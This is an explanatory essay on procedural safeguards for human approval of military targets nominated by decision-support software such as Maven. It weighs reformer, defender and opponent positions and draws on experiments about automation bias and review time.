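# Procedural safeguards for human approval of targets nominated by algorithms

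## From machine nomination to approved strike

In military targeting, an armed force chooses what to attack, matches weapons to it and checks the result afterwards. Several armed forces now do part of this work with decision-support systems, which analyse data and recommend targets or actions but leave the decision to use force to a person. A nomination is the software's proposal of a person, object or place as a possible target, and an officer has to approve it before anyone fires. Procedural safeguards are rules about this approval that set, for example, how long the officer must spend on a case, who else has to look at it, and what a crew must check just before it releases a weapon.

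### What the software does

The best-documented system is the American Maven Smart System, which grew out of a Pentagon programme started in 2017 and runs on Palantir software. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Maven brings drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents together on one map. In 2024 it drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. Computer-vision models draw a yellow box around each possible target in the incoming video, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. Once a user selects a target, the program proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons for the job. The user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch its effects on the same screen. Language models, added later, answer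 typed questions and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

The appeal of machine nomination is its efficiency. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's first director, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff behind it. The comparison measures efficiency and does not include a count of wrong targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, Maven helped to identify top-priority targets and choose the weapons for them in the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

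Maven is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks the civilian, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system harms nobody until a person believes it and acts. Preventing that harm therefore depends heavily on whether the person can challenge or disregard the output.

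The line between a system that nominates targets and one that strikes them can blur. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the Patriot air-defence missile, which has a manual mode, where an operator decides whether to fire at the target the system has selected, and an auto-fire mode, where the system fires by itself. The term "autonomous weapons" also has no agreed meaning, as Tan notes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). A bill from a House committee would extend the Pentagon's directive on such weapons, 3000.09, to cover mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

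Diplomats and campaigners who debate these weapons often ask for "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but the phrase has no agreed definition. Under most versions, a person who approves a target has meaningful control only if they understand what the system can and cannot do, know enough about the particular target to judge it, have the time and authority to refuse, and answer for the result.

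### One building, step by step

Two documents from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff give the fullest public account of the steps between nomination and strike. *Target Development Standards* (2016) sets rules for single targets, and *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out the doctrine for the whole cycle. Some details have probably changed since. In *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, Amoussou (2026) reports, citing internal documents seen by Bloomberg, that the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026 that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets.

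A hypothetical warehouse stands on the edge of a town. Lorries that earlier visited a known rocket depot have stopped at the warehouse on four nights, and two phones belonging to members of a rocket unit have connected to the nearest mast. A bakery is next door, and a clinic is sixty metres away.

Software can do nearly all the work of nomination. A vision model picks out the lorries, another program matches the phones, and the warehouse comes up on an analyst's screen as a possible weapons store. Blanchard and Bruun describe the same method for people: software can indicate someone as a potential target because that person's daily pattern of life correlates with the patterns of existing suspects. A correlation is some way short of a sighting of rockets, and the lorries may be bringing flour to the bakery. The analyst's part is to confirm or reject the label and decide whether the warehouse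 deserves more work. Under the US standards a separate quality-control check follows, and a file that fails it goes back to the sender with the reasons. (American doctrine also uses "nomination" much later, when a command asks to put a listed target on the schedule for attack. The word below has only the first sense.)

In target development, analysts find out what the warehouse is, what it does and what surrounds it. They build an electronic folder with its location and boundaries, its function, the expected effect of losing it, nearby civilian objects and the sources for each entry. Software can fetch records, summarise documents and map the neighbourhood, but determining the warehouse's function is harder. US doctrine defines a target as something that performs a function for the enemy. NATO's *AJP-3.9* has a broader definition, under which any structure or person against which a force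 can use a capability may count. Aerial video of lorries at night does not establish what is inside the building, so an analyst has to find stronger evidence.

The next step is vetting, a check that the intelligence is accurate and current. The command sends the folder to the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the agency that handles satellite imagery, and each votes on whether the description of the warehouse is right. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow four votes: concur, concur with comments, nonconcur (with reasons) and abstain. An agency with no expertise or intelligence of its own on the warehouse must abstain and say so. If an agency never answers, staff may not record that as an abstention and must tell whoever validates the target that the agency did not vote. Agencies routinely get ten working days for a session of about twenty candidates, or 48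 hours if the command can justify the hurry with more than the words "operational necessity".

Software can collect the reports behind a target folder and point out where they conflict, but the agencies have to determine whether two reports came from the same informant.

The votes are not binding. The 2016 standards advise commanders against skipping vetting but allow it. The 2018 doctrine makes vetting optional for targets that are dual-use or carry a high risk of error, on the ground that vetting everything would strain the agencies and draw effort away from the risky cases. It also lets the commander strike regardless of the agencies' response. A nonconcur vote is therefore an alert that the commander can dismiss, rather than a hard stop, which would block the target until someone met a condition, such as providing a new source.

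During validation, operations staff check whether a strike would fit the commander's orders, and a legal adviser makes a recommendation on whether it would be lawful. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, to take feasible precautions, and to refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The commander, or a general or admiral with delegated authority, then decides. Software can instantly compare the warehouse's coordinates with the no-strike list of protected places, such as schools and hospitals, but it will miss the clinic if it opened last month and nobody has added it to the list. US forces validate a target twice, once for planning and again for attack, because the surroundings change. Commands also set a date after which the intelligence on a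 listed target expires.

A collateral damage estimate forecasts the harm to civilians and civilian objects. Programs can model the blast of a given bomb and produce a casualty figure. If the clinic lies within the radius that the first level of the US method prescribes, analysts must record what it is and its distance and direction from the warehouse. The figure then goes to the lawyer and the commander, who must weigh it against the value of destroying the warehouse. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that decision may not rest on a numerical process alone, and cases above a set level of expected harm go up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The legal scholar Jessica Dorsey fears that the decision will rest on the number anyway. In *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), she cites the "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", a numerical threshold for expected civilian casualties,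 as a case where people rely on calculation at the expense of judgement, and she expects software to make this worse by adding speed and scale.

In the planned version of the process, the commander usually approves, rejects or changes a list of targets. Planners have already ranked the targets and matched weapons to them, which software can speed up. Staff have also condensed each target's folder into a brief, and the commander normally receives a summary of the plan, so the person with the most authority over a target may have seen the least evidence about it.

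The strike calls for positive identification, the required level of certainty that a target is what the attackers believe it to be. Software can track movement around the warehouse and match live video to the folder. People have to confirm that the location is right and the target still matters, and they can call off the attack.

The last step in the cycle is assessment. Programs compare images from before and after the strike, and analysts judge the damage, the weapon's performance, the harm to civilians and whether a second strike is needed. If the target was misidentified and the rubble is full of flour, for example, assessment may be the attacking side's first chance to discover the error, provided someone checks.

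### When the target will not wait

So far the warehouse has been a deliberate target, one that planners know about hours or more before the strike. A force must strike a time-sensitive target, such as a launcher that has just left its shelter, soon or lose it. American doctrine handles targets that come up during the current day through "dynamic targeting", a chain of six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* notes that researchers have already matched AI methods to the functions in that chain.

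The same general standards apply in both cases, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that staff may know a dynamic target in less detail before they attack it. A single aircraft with both sensors and weapons can complete the whole chain with a much shorter approval. If men start loading long crates onto a lorry at the warehouse tonight, a commander may decide that the strike can no longer wait, which leaves minutes for vetting instead of ten working days. A safeguard that takes days can then help only if someone has already applied it.

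### How approval becomes a formality

According to CSIS, a Maven user still orders the strike, while the software speeds up the steps that lead to it. Even if that is accurate, the user's decision can still be a formality.

The simplest constraint on review time is the number of targets. US forces hit 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 within the first week, Bloomberg reported in *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). A thousand a day is one every 86 seconds. Ten approving officers working round the clock would have a little over 14 minutes for each target. At twenty candidates a session, vetting the same thousand would take fifty sessions. These figures overstate the problem somewhat, since planners had probably developed many of the first day's targets long before the war. But a stock of prepared targets runs down and goes out of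 date, and General Kurilla, a former head of Central Command, described a system built to deal "dynamically" with over a thousand targets every 24 hours, in remarks carried by ABC 17 News. At that operational tempo, the pace at which a force finds and strikes targets, the time available for each case depends on how many are waiting, however difficult the case is.

An essay on The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes commanders who work under a ninety-second time limit and are accountable for recommendations they neither produced nor reviewed. The ninety-second figure is illustrative, not measured, though journalists have reported reviews of well under a minute in Gaza.

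More time does little to help a reviewer who cannot see the evidence, and according to the same essay, commanders cannot fully audit what the software gives them. In the warehouse case, the officer might see a map, a label and a score, but not the lorries' other stops or the data that the program discarded as noise. Blanchard and Bruun add that AI systems can fail in ways that people barely notice until serious harm has occurred.

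Reviewing officers also face pressure to approve strikes, because approval is safer for them even when it is the worse decision. An officer who rejects a strike on a real rocket store may have to explain the rockets later fired from it, while one who approves a strike on a bakery's flour store may never learn of the mistake.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even against contrary evidence, makes all of this worse. It can lead someone to act on a wrong recommendation, or to miss a danger because the machine raised no warning, as when a clinic is missing from the no-strike list. Software that is usually right may encourage this bias more than software that is often wrong, because checking it rarely finds an error.

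Sources disagree about how far these pressures reduce human approval to a formality. CSIS holds that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, partly because humans validate the AI's labels, but offers no error rates to support this. Dorsey objects that people treat errors in such software as harmless because they presume a human will catch them. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, go further and argue from the reported Israeli use of these systems that they can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement. Critics told a hearing in Washington in September 2026 that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate it, as Oliverio reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). By then a US strike had hit a school in Minab, Iran, though early reports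 could not establish whether AI had played any part.

### Six safeguards and where they enter

Six kinds of rule are meant to keep human approval from becoming a formality. Each can be implemented as an alert or a hard stop.

- A minimum review time sets the least time a reviewer must spend on a case before an approval counts. It applies at validation and at the commander's approval, and could apply to the analyst who first confirms the software's label.
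- A limit on cases per reviewer caps how many nominations one person may decide in a session or a shift. It belongs at the same points, and also at vetting, where the US guideline of about twenty candidates is a loose version of it.
- Independent corroboration is confirmation from a source or analyst that does not share the first one's data or assumptions. It enters during target development and vetting, before anyone has a stake in the strike going ahead.
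- A last look is a check for civilians, or for changes at the target, just before a strike. It comes after approval and is the only one of the six that can catch a family who moved into the warehouse this morning.
- A dissent channel lets an analyst, lawyer or crew member record an objection and get it to someone who can stop the strike. A devil's advocate, whose assigned job is to argue against the prevailing judgement, supplies an objection when nobody volunteers one. Dissent can enter anywhere from vetting to the moment of release, while a devil's advocate fits best at validation.
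- Red-teaming assigns people to attack a target list, or the software behind it, in order to find its errors. A red team can test the software before a war and the list before approval, and can go back over a sample of past approvals once assessments come in.

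## Three views of what approval rules can achieve

Lawyers, officers and campaigners disagree about how much approval rules can achieve. Reformers think the rules can make approval a real judgement if they give the reviewer enough time, information and independence. Defenders of existing procedure think the targeting process already contains the necessary checks, and that adding fixed steps would slow it down and perhaps lead to deaths. Opponents of mass nomination think no approval step can make up for software that proposes targets in bulk, so armed forces should limit the scale of the practice or stop it. Some of the people and organisations below agree with parts of two of these views.

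### Rules can make approval real

Reformers start from the law of armed conflict, which puts its duties on the people who plan and decide on attacks. Zhou, of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), and Greipl, of the Geneva Academy (a research centre for humanitarian law), set out the position in the ICRC's *Artificial intelligence in military decision making* (2024). They accept that armed forces may use software to help identify people and objects, choose weapons and estimate collateral damage. But they hold that where the law requires a decision, such as whether someone is a lawful target, the software's output can inform human judgement and must not replace it.

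A person can exercise judgement only under certain conditions. Human Rights Watch makes this point most plainly in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), although its main demand matches the opponents' position. The law presupposes a decision-maker with the training, information, time and procedures needed to judge, and an officer who lacks them signs an approval without making the decision.

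Reformers conclude that armed forces can supply what is missing. In the warehouse case, an officer who could see the lorries' full routes, had an hour to check them and faced no career penalty for refusing might well discover that the lorries also stop at a flour mill. The software does not prevent an army from providing any of this. Reformers argue that approval becomes a formality because of staffing, deadlines and screen design, all of which a commander can change by order.

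The most detailed recent version is *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), published in Just Security and written by staff at the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an organisation that works to reduce civilian casualties. The paper reviews the military AI bills then before the US Senate and finds that most treat human judgement as the main safeguard without defining the conditions for it. The bills do not specify how much time, information and independence an operator needs, or settle whether someone who must validate hundreds of recommendations under time pressure can exercise independent judgement at all. They also do not deal with the pace and scale of operations.

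The same authors doubt that a check at the end of the process is enough. They question whether an operator has meaningful control when approving the software's final output without looking at the data, assumptions and steps behind it. Using a program to sort satellite images seems to add little risk if an analyst then checks the images. The harder cases are programs that nominate targets, infer a threat from someone's pattern of life or recommend a strike. Reformers therefore want scrutiny during target development as well as when the commander gives approval. They also want training to cover more than operating the software, so that reviewers know when its outputs are less reliable, how to question them and how to pass doubts up the chain of command.

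Some evidence suggests that human judgment can add value. Just Security reports that in early testing, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and that Maven's accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow. The software has probably improved a good deal since. The test also did not measure whether analysts notice when a label the program has already shown them is wrong. Automation bias affects that task, but not identifying tanks unaided.

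Dorsey and Bo want regulators, armed forces and engineers to stop treating decision-support systems as harmless compared with autonomous weapons. Some lawyers who share this view want designers to restore the pauses that engineers built the software to remove. They would also slow down the decisions with the most at stake.

Reformers differ over how much new law this requires. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, the ICRC treats existing law as the starting point and asks states to identify where further legal, policy or operational measures may be necessary. The Center for Civilians in Conflict piece calls on Congress to legislate and argues that the current bills leave out too much. *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026), an essay on the international law blog Opinio Juris, is closer to the opponents' view. It holds that some systems reduce the human to a "nominal input" with no legal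 or moral reflection, and describes the turn to decision-support systems as an attempt to make controversial AI weapons look legitimate. But its remedy is context-specific human judgement, which the reformers also want to secure.

The reformers' case is incomplete because they have mostly described the conditions without measuring them. A rule needs a specific figure, but "enough time" could mean four minutes or four hours.

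### The checks already exist

The Israeli military says it uses its AI systems only for intelligence-gathering, at an early stage of targeting, and that corroboration, further evaluation and review by legal advisers follow. It says human analysts make the final decisions and that those decisions comply with the law of armed conflict. Its legal defenders add that a commander must consider the sensor data, the dates of the images and the intercepted messages behind a proposed target, and then use professional discretion, which would mean that the approving officer sees far more than a label and a score.

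These defenders reject the charge that software proposes targets too fast for anyone to take proper precautions. They say critics who make it confuse the speed of the first step with the speed of the whole process, because the later steps remain in place however a target is proposed. On their view, it would not matter in the warehouse case whether a program found the lorries in a second or an analyst found them in three weeks, as long as the analysts, the lawyer and the commander then did their work.

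American officials have made a similar case about Iran. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions" (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that operators and their commanders, rather than the software, are accountable for whether a use of AI is lawful. The law already contains a test for mistaken strikes. According to Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output behind the strike.

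Unlike a fixed rule, a standard of reasonableness adapts to circumstances. Ten minutes of compulsory review is too long for a launcher that is about to fire and much too short for a block of flats. Defenders of the standard argue that a commander who answers personally for the result will choose better than a drafter in Washington or Geneva who has never seen the target. But the standard is vague. As Lyngaas notes, the law sets no explicit limit on where in the process a force may use AI, and the Pentagon's 2023 directive calls for "appropriate" human judgement without defining it. Defenders value that latitude, while reformers see it as a gap to be filled.

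In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, David Deptula, a retired lieutenant general who led air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, argued that restrictive approval rules can do harm by delaying or preventing strikes. At the start of that war, he recalled, the four-star general in charge of Central Command had to approve every bomb. The restrictive rules once led US forces to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and Deptula asked how many people died as a result. In 2015, planners working against ISIS in Syria told him that approval of a target could take more than 45 days, because some strikes required complete certainty that they would cause no collateral damage.

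Deptula thinks a war with China would make such procedures unworkable. He expects thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day, compared with a handful of daily sorties in the wars of the previous two decades. Many would be plainly military, such as an invasion force crossing the Taiwan Strait, or the commander of China's rocket forces in a deep bunker with no civilians nearby. In his view, spending hours checking for civilian buildings near a troopship would only give the enemy more time.

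His examples show that approval rules can cause harmful delays. They are weaker evidence about the six safeguards, since the delays he describes came from a single senior approver and a demand for zero harm. Nobody can know what the death of Mullah Omar would have changed. In the same article, an anonymous defence official called the reality of fighting at speed "terrifying". The official said that using speed as an advantage puts civilians at much higher risk, and that Chinese jamming could send weapons aimed at military targets into civilian ones.

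Some defenders hope that software will remove the conflict between speed and care. Palantir engineers showed the magazine a tool that searches a set distance around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing. It always checks the no-strike list, but the customer chooses the distance, the other data and the number of searches, so the thoroughness of the check depends on the customer. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies technology and security, concluded that decision-support systems could make ammunition resupply and the planning of air operations faster, with fewer people, while preserving quality and human judgement. Neither case tests whether a reviewer notices a wrong nomination.

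This camp is not fully united. Israeli and Pentagon spokespeople rely on the thoroughness of existing checks, while Deptula complains that earlier checks were too thorough. A process that spends 45 days on one target cannot approve a thousand targets in a day unless somebody removes checks, hands them to software or hires many more reviewers. General Kurilla's account of Central Command suggests hiring, since the need for people to review and approve targets grew with the data. However, the exercises in which about 20 people with Maven matched a cell of more than 2,000 suggest that fewer people may be needed.

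Houston Cantwell, a retired brigadier general at the same think tank as Deptula, draws a different lesson from Afghanistan. In 2010 he was flying one of two F-16s over an army convoy when fighters in a town opened fire on it. The rules allowed him to bomb the buildings they were firing from, but he and his wingman held back because they feared for the civilians nearby. Waiting was easier because the enemy fire was not very effective. A gunship arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the positions. Corn described the Pentagon's present approach as sprinting with scissors, though he accepts that a military may have to take risks with speed.

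### No approval step can rescue mass nomination

The opponents' philosophical argument comes from Neil Renic, who studies the regulation of armed conflict, and Elke Schwarz, a political theorist. In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), they argue that much of the worst violence in history was carried out without strong emotion. They are replying to supporters of autonomous weapons, who often point out that soldiers commit atrocities out of rage, fear and hatred, which machines do not feel. In colonial wars, ethnic cleansing and genocide, the killers sorted people into a category and divided the work so that each participant had only a small share of the responsibility. Renic and Schwarz's examples include the British sweeps of the Second Boer War, in which the army counted a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded and cleared civilians from the land.

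They object to "intensified systematization", in which calculation, classification and optimisation take over the act of killing, but not to all system in war, since armies have always had drill and procedure, and the laws of war are themselves a system. They expect intensified systematization to do two kinds of damage. First, it reduces the people targeted to a category and gives them no chance to show that they do not belong there. A baker whose phone and movements resemble a fighter's, for example, cannot explain why. Second, those who do the killing act under authority and by routine, which weakens their sense that they are deciding anything.

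*Crimes of Dispassion* is about autonomous weapons, but *Inhuman-in-the-loop* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) applies its argument to Israel's use of AI targeting in Gaza, where people still approved the strikes. According to a summary from Utrecht University, human control and the sense of responsibility diminish as targeting becomes a routine, computerised procedure. If that is right, approval rules do not address the problem, because an officer working through a queue of nominations is already part of the routine. A minimum review time slows the queue without changing what the officer is doing. However, the evidence is historical analogy, which cannot by itself establish whether approving officers actually lose their sense of responsibility, or whether a second analyst or a devil's advocate could restore it.

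In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, the British campaign group Article 36 calls on states to stop using AI systems as a basis for target recommendations until international rules are in place. It argues that the law depends on moments of "morally engaged human decision-making", which these systems threaten to undermine. It wants rules that would stop software from being the primary basis for a life-and-death decision and let people refuse the use of their personal data for targeting. Some states say the technology could protect civilians. Article 36 replies that imagined benefits should not outweigh the harm civilians have actually suffered, and that the pattern so far has been more attacks with little human evaluation.

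The broadest statement of this position came on 15 June 2026, when Access Now (2026), a digital rights organisation, and Amnesty International announced a call by more than 200 organisations and individuals for states to stop using AI tools in targeting immediately. The list under Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare* is longer, with 137 organisations, including Article 36, and 165 individuals, including Schwarz and many Google employees. The signatories write that "currently no technical or procedural fixes" can prevent the consequences of AI-accelerated warfare. They also think that promises of a human in the loop are themselves harmful, because they help to make the practice normal. They ask companies to stop selling AI tools for targeting.

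The opponents' argument from scale does not depend on moral psychology. According to Just Security, the first day's targets in Iran were reportedly ten times as many as US forces could process before Maven. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a force used to strike 100 targets a day, 10 of them by mistake. Software now nominates 1,000 a day with the same share of errors, so 100 are wrong. New approval rules would have to catch 90 of those errors to bring mistaken strikes back to 10 a day. Rules that caught half would leave 50. A defender could answer that more strikes may end a war sooner, or that the software makes a smaller share of errors than people did. Opponents still want to limit the volume of targets, because a safeguard can improve every decision and still leave more civilians dead than before.

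Human Rights Watch adds a legal argument against the defenders' flexible standard. The law requires "feasible" precautions, and what is feasible depends on the circumstances, including the time available. A force that adopts an AI-enabled method has often chosen to have less time, and Human Rights Watch holds that it cannot then use the lack of time to excuse skipping precautions. This argument seems strong for deliberate targets, where the attacker sets the timetable, but weaker for a launcher about to fire, where the enemy does.

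Opponents disagree about how permanent a ban should be. Human Rights Watch wants a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states meet certain conditions, including that systems stay within the cognitive capacity of their users and that decisions on the use of force are always informed and deliberate. Reformers could accept those conditions, but they would improve the rules while the systems remain in use, whereas Human Rights Watch wants their use suspended until the rules exist. The joint statement also leaves room for later use, since it is limited to AI systems "in their current form". Jimena Viveros Álvarez's *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (ICRC blog, 2024) leaves less room because it treats the risks as permanent. Renic and Schwarz's objection would also be hard to meet with any set of conditions, because it applies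 even to careful classification.

In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar who defends autonomous weapons against many of these criticisms, asks a question that he thinks opponents tend to avoid, which is whether they reject any comparison between humans and machines or only believe that machines will always do worse. Bo had called the comparison conceptually problematic, and Schwarz and Renic had called it unproductive, though Heller finds them ambivalent. For decision-support systems, the fair comparison is between officers who use the software and officers who do not. If officers who used it killed fewer civilians for the same military result, opponents would have to explain why those officers should stop using it.

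### What evidence could settle

Part of this dispute is moral, and experiments cannot settle that part. Someone who thinks that sorting a population by data to find targets wrongs the people in it will think so even if the sorting is accurate. Much of the rest depends on facts that people can investigate.

- Does added time improve judgement? Reformers need it to. If officers with ten minutes approve the same wrong nominations as officers with one, a minimum review time only adds delay.
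- Can corroboration be independent? The Israeli defence leans heavily on later confirmation of what the software proposes. If the confirming analyst starts from the machine's label, or the second source is a report based on the same phone data, two agreeing sources are really one.
- Do late checks and dissent change decisions? The useful figure is how many strikes commanders cancel or alter because of them. A low number would be ambiguous, since it could mean that the target lists were good or that nobody listened.
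- Do rules survive a high operational tempo? A safeguard that works in an exercise may be the first thing a force drops in a war. According to Just Security, reporting up to July 2026 indicated that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike on the school in Minab, though the Pentagon had not yet publicly completed its investigation. If forces regularly set the rules aside under pressure, the opponents are right in practice even if careful approval is possible in principle.
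- What do the rules cost? A few minutes spent on a warehouse that will still be there tomorrow cost very little. The same few minutes may let a launcher fire. The defenders' objection is therefore only as strong as the share of targets that really cannot wait, and that share will differ between a war against ISIS and a war over Taiwan.

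## Minimum review times and limits on cases per reviewer

Most reformers who want officers to have enough time to judge a nomination do not say how much time is enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US AI policy group, has proposed a figure. In its *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, the policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik argues that Congress should require at least five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the resulting attack.

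The rule would cover lethal decisions about people, vehicles, ships and aircraft when time is not critical. Commanders could waive it for operational need. It would exclude systems that shoot down incoming rockets and shells, because those systems have only milliseconds or seconds to respond. The armed services could set longer review times, for instance where many civilians live near the target.

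Viteznik bases the five-second figure on research into other tasks, which suggests a lower limit of about three seconds and an upper limit of about ten. Drivers who take back control from an automated car need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of the road, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven. Studies of aids for telling friend from foe in combat found that people identified others noticeably worse when position updates arrived about ten seconds late.

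Both lines of research are about keeping up with a moving scene, which is different from checking a target. Unlike a driver, who can see the road, an officer reviewing the warehouse has to find out where the lorries stopped on other nights. The ten-second limit is even less relevant, because the warehouse will still be there in an hour. Five seconds may be a fair estimate of the time needed to take in what is on a screen.

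The five-second floor would have changed little in the best-known cases. Journalists reported reviews of about twenty seconds in Gaza, which the rule would have permitted, though others dispute that figure. ARI's own example is a Patriot missile crew that shot down a British Tornado jet during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the operator had less than ten seconds to decide. Viteznik concedes that five seconds would not have solved that problem. The rule might not even have covered the crew, because the proposal excludes defence against incoming munitions. ICRC advisers Ruben Stewart and Georgia Hinds write in Wavell Room's *Algorithms of war* that the Patriot system had misclassified friendly aircraft as attacking missiles. With its waivers and exclusions, the floor would apply mainly to decisions that are not urgent, for which five seconds is far too short.

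A minimum review time of several minutes would have ruled out twenty-second reviews. Whether it would have stopped any wrong strikes depends on what evidence the officers could have opened in that time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats time as only one of several conditions of effective oversight, and warns that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

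### From minutes per case to cases per shift

Any minimum time implies a cap. The most cases that one reviewer can decide is the length of the shift divided by the minimum time per case. For an eight-hour shift without breaks, the results are:

| Minimum time per case | Most cases in eight hours |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 5,760 |
| 20 seconds | 1,440 |
| 2 minutes | 240 |
| 10 minutes | 48 |
| 30 minutes | 16 |
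| 1 hour | 8 |

A force needs both rules because each is easy to evade without the other. If a force caps reviewers at 48 cases a shift but sets no minimum time, a reviewer who spends twenty seconds on each case will finish in 16 minutes, which will suit a commander who wants the list quickly. The cap limits the number of approvals but does not improve any of them. The American guideline for vetting, about twenty candidates in ten working days, allows half a day for each candidate, but it works as a deadline and not as a minimum.

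Suppose a force requires at least ten minutes per case but doesn't limit the number of cases per reviewer. A reviewer can open six cases at once and run their timers simultaneously, or work a sixteen-hour shift and decide the last cases half asleep. Staff can also put a dozen buildings into one "case". Preventing this would require software that times only one case at a time for each reviewer, rules that define a case as a single target, and a separate limit on hours on duty. Even then, a reviewer can decide in twenty seconds and spend the rest of the ten minutes on something else.

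Too many cases can also make diligent reviewers less effective. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline answers or on the system's known weaknesses. The workshops were small and recorded experiences rather than error rates, but they suggest that reviewers with more cases than they can check need either a shorter queue or an official rule about what to skip, because otherwise each reviewer will make up their own.

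### What hurry does to a reviewer

The case for a minimum review time depends on the assumption that people accept more bad advice when they are in a hurry. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested this on 316 people in the United States, who solved online logic puzzles by using a list of symptoms and rules to choose a medicine for a sick alien. A simulated AI adviser recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 percent of the time, and a wrong one the other 20 percent. Some participants worked without a clock. The others saw two countdowns, one for the whole 20-minute session and one for the recommended 60 seconds per puzzle.

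Among people who saw the advice together with the puzzle, those with a clock followed wrong or inferior advice 59 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for those without one. They also spent less time on each puzzle, averaging 41 seconds instead of 76. The clock made less difference among people who had to answer before they saw the advice, raising the rate from 36 to 44 percent.

Among people who saw the advice at the start, average accuracy fell only slightly, from 77 percent without the time limit to 74 percent with it, because the adviser was usually right and following it saved time. An armed force that measured only its officers' overall accuracy could easily miss the harm a time limit does in cases where the software is wrong.

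In an earlier experiment with 159 people, the same researchers switched the clock on and off in five-minute blocks. People who had worked against the clock kept working fast after it was removed. This is probably why the difference in reliance between timed and untimed blocks was small enough to be due to chance. If officers behave the same way, their habit of reviewing quickly may persist when a force introduces a ten-minute rule after a month of twenty-second reviews.

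Swaroop and colleagues also found that people differed in how much they relied on the adviser, and that this difference lasted throughout a session. Only the half who relied less on the adviser did better with it than either they or the adviser would have done alone. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under time pressure, answering first raised the accuracy of those who relied more from 55 to 70 percent but did little for the others. A uniform minimum time would therefore slow down some reviewers who do not need it. I am wary of tailoring the rule to each reviewer, though, because a commander short of reviewers has a reason to classify everyone as careful.

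### Waiting and checking

A rule can block approval until a set time has passed (an enforced wait) or until the reviewer has completed a step such as recording their own judgement or opening the evidence (an active check).

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested fixed review times. They asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass a class, with an AI prediction on the screen. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student and could not move on early. The researchers told them that the AI was 85 percent accurate, then reversed some of its correct predictions. Participants rejected these planted errors 48 percent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent when they had 25. The extra time helped, but even with 25 seconds participants accepted about a third of the planted errors. The sample was also small and the statistical margin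 thin.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared making people wait for an AI's suggestion with other ways of presenting it. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to do one of three things before seeing the suggestion: wait 30 seconds, give their own answer, or press a button.

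When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for people who faced one of the three obstacles. The obstacles did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that checking works better than waiting. But the wait came before the advice, while participants could look at the meal and form their own view. ARI's five seconds would come after the officer has seen the machine's recommendation. Participants in Rastogi's experiment also waited with the answer in view and still improved, so the order may matter less than it seems.

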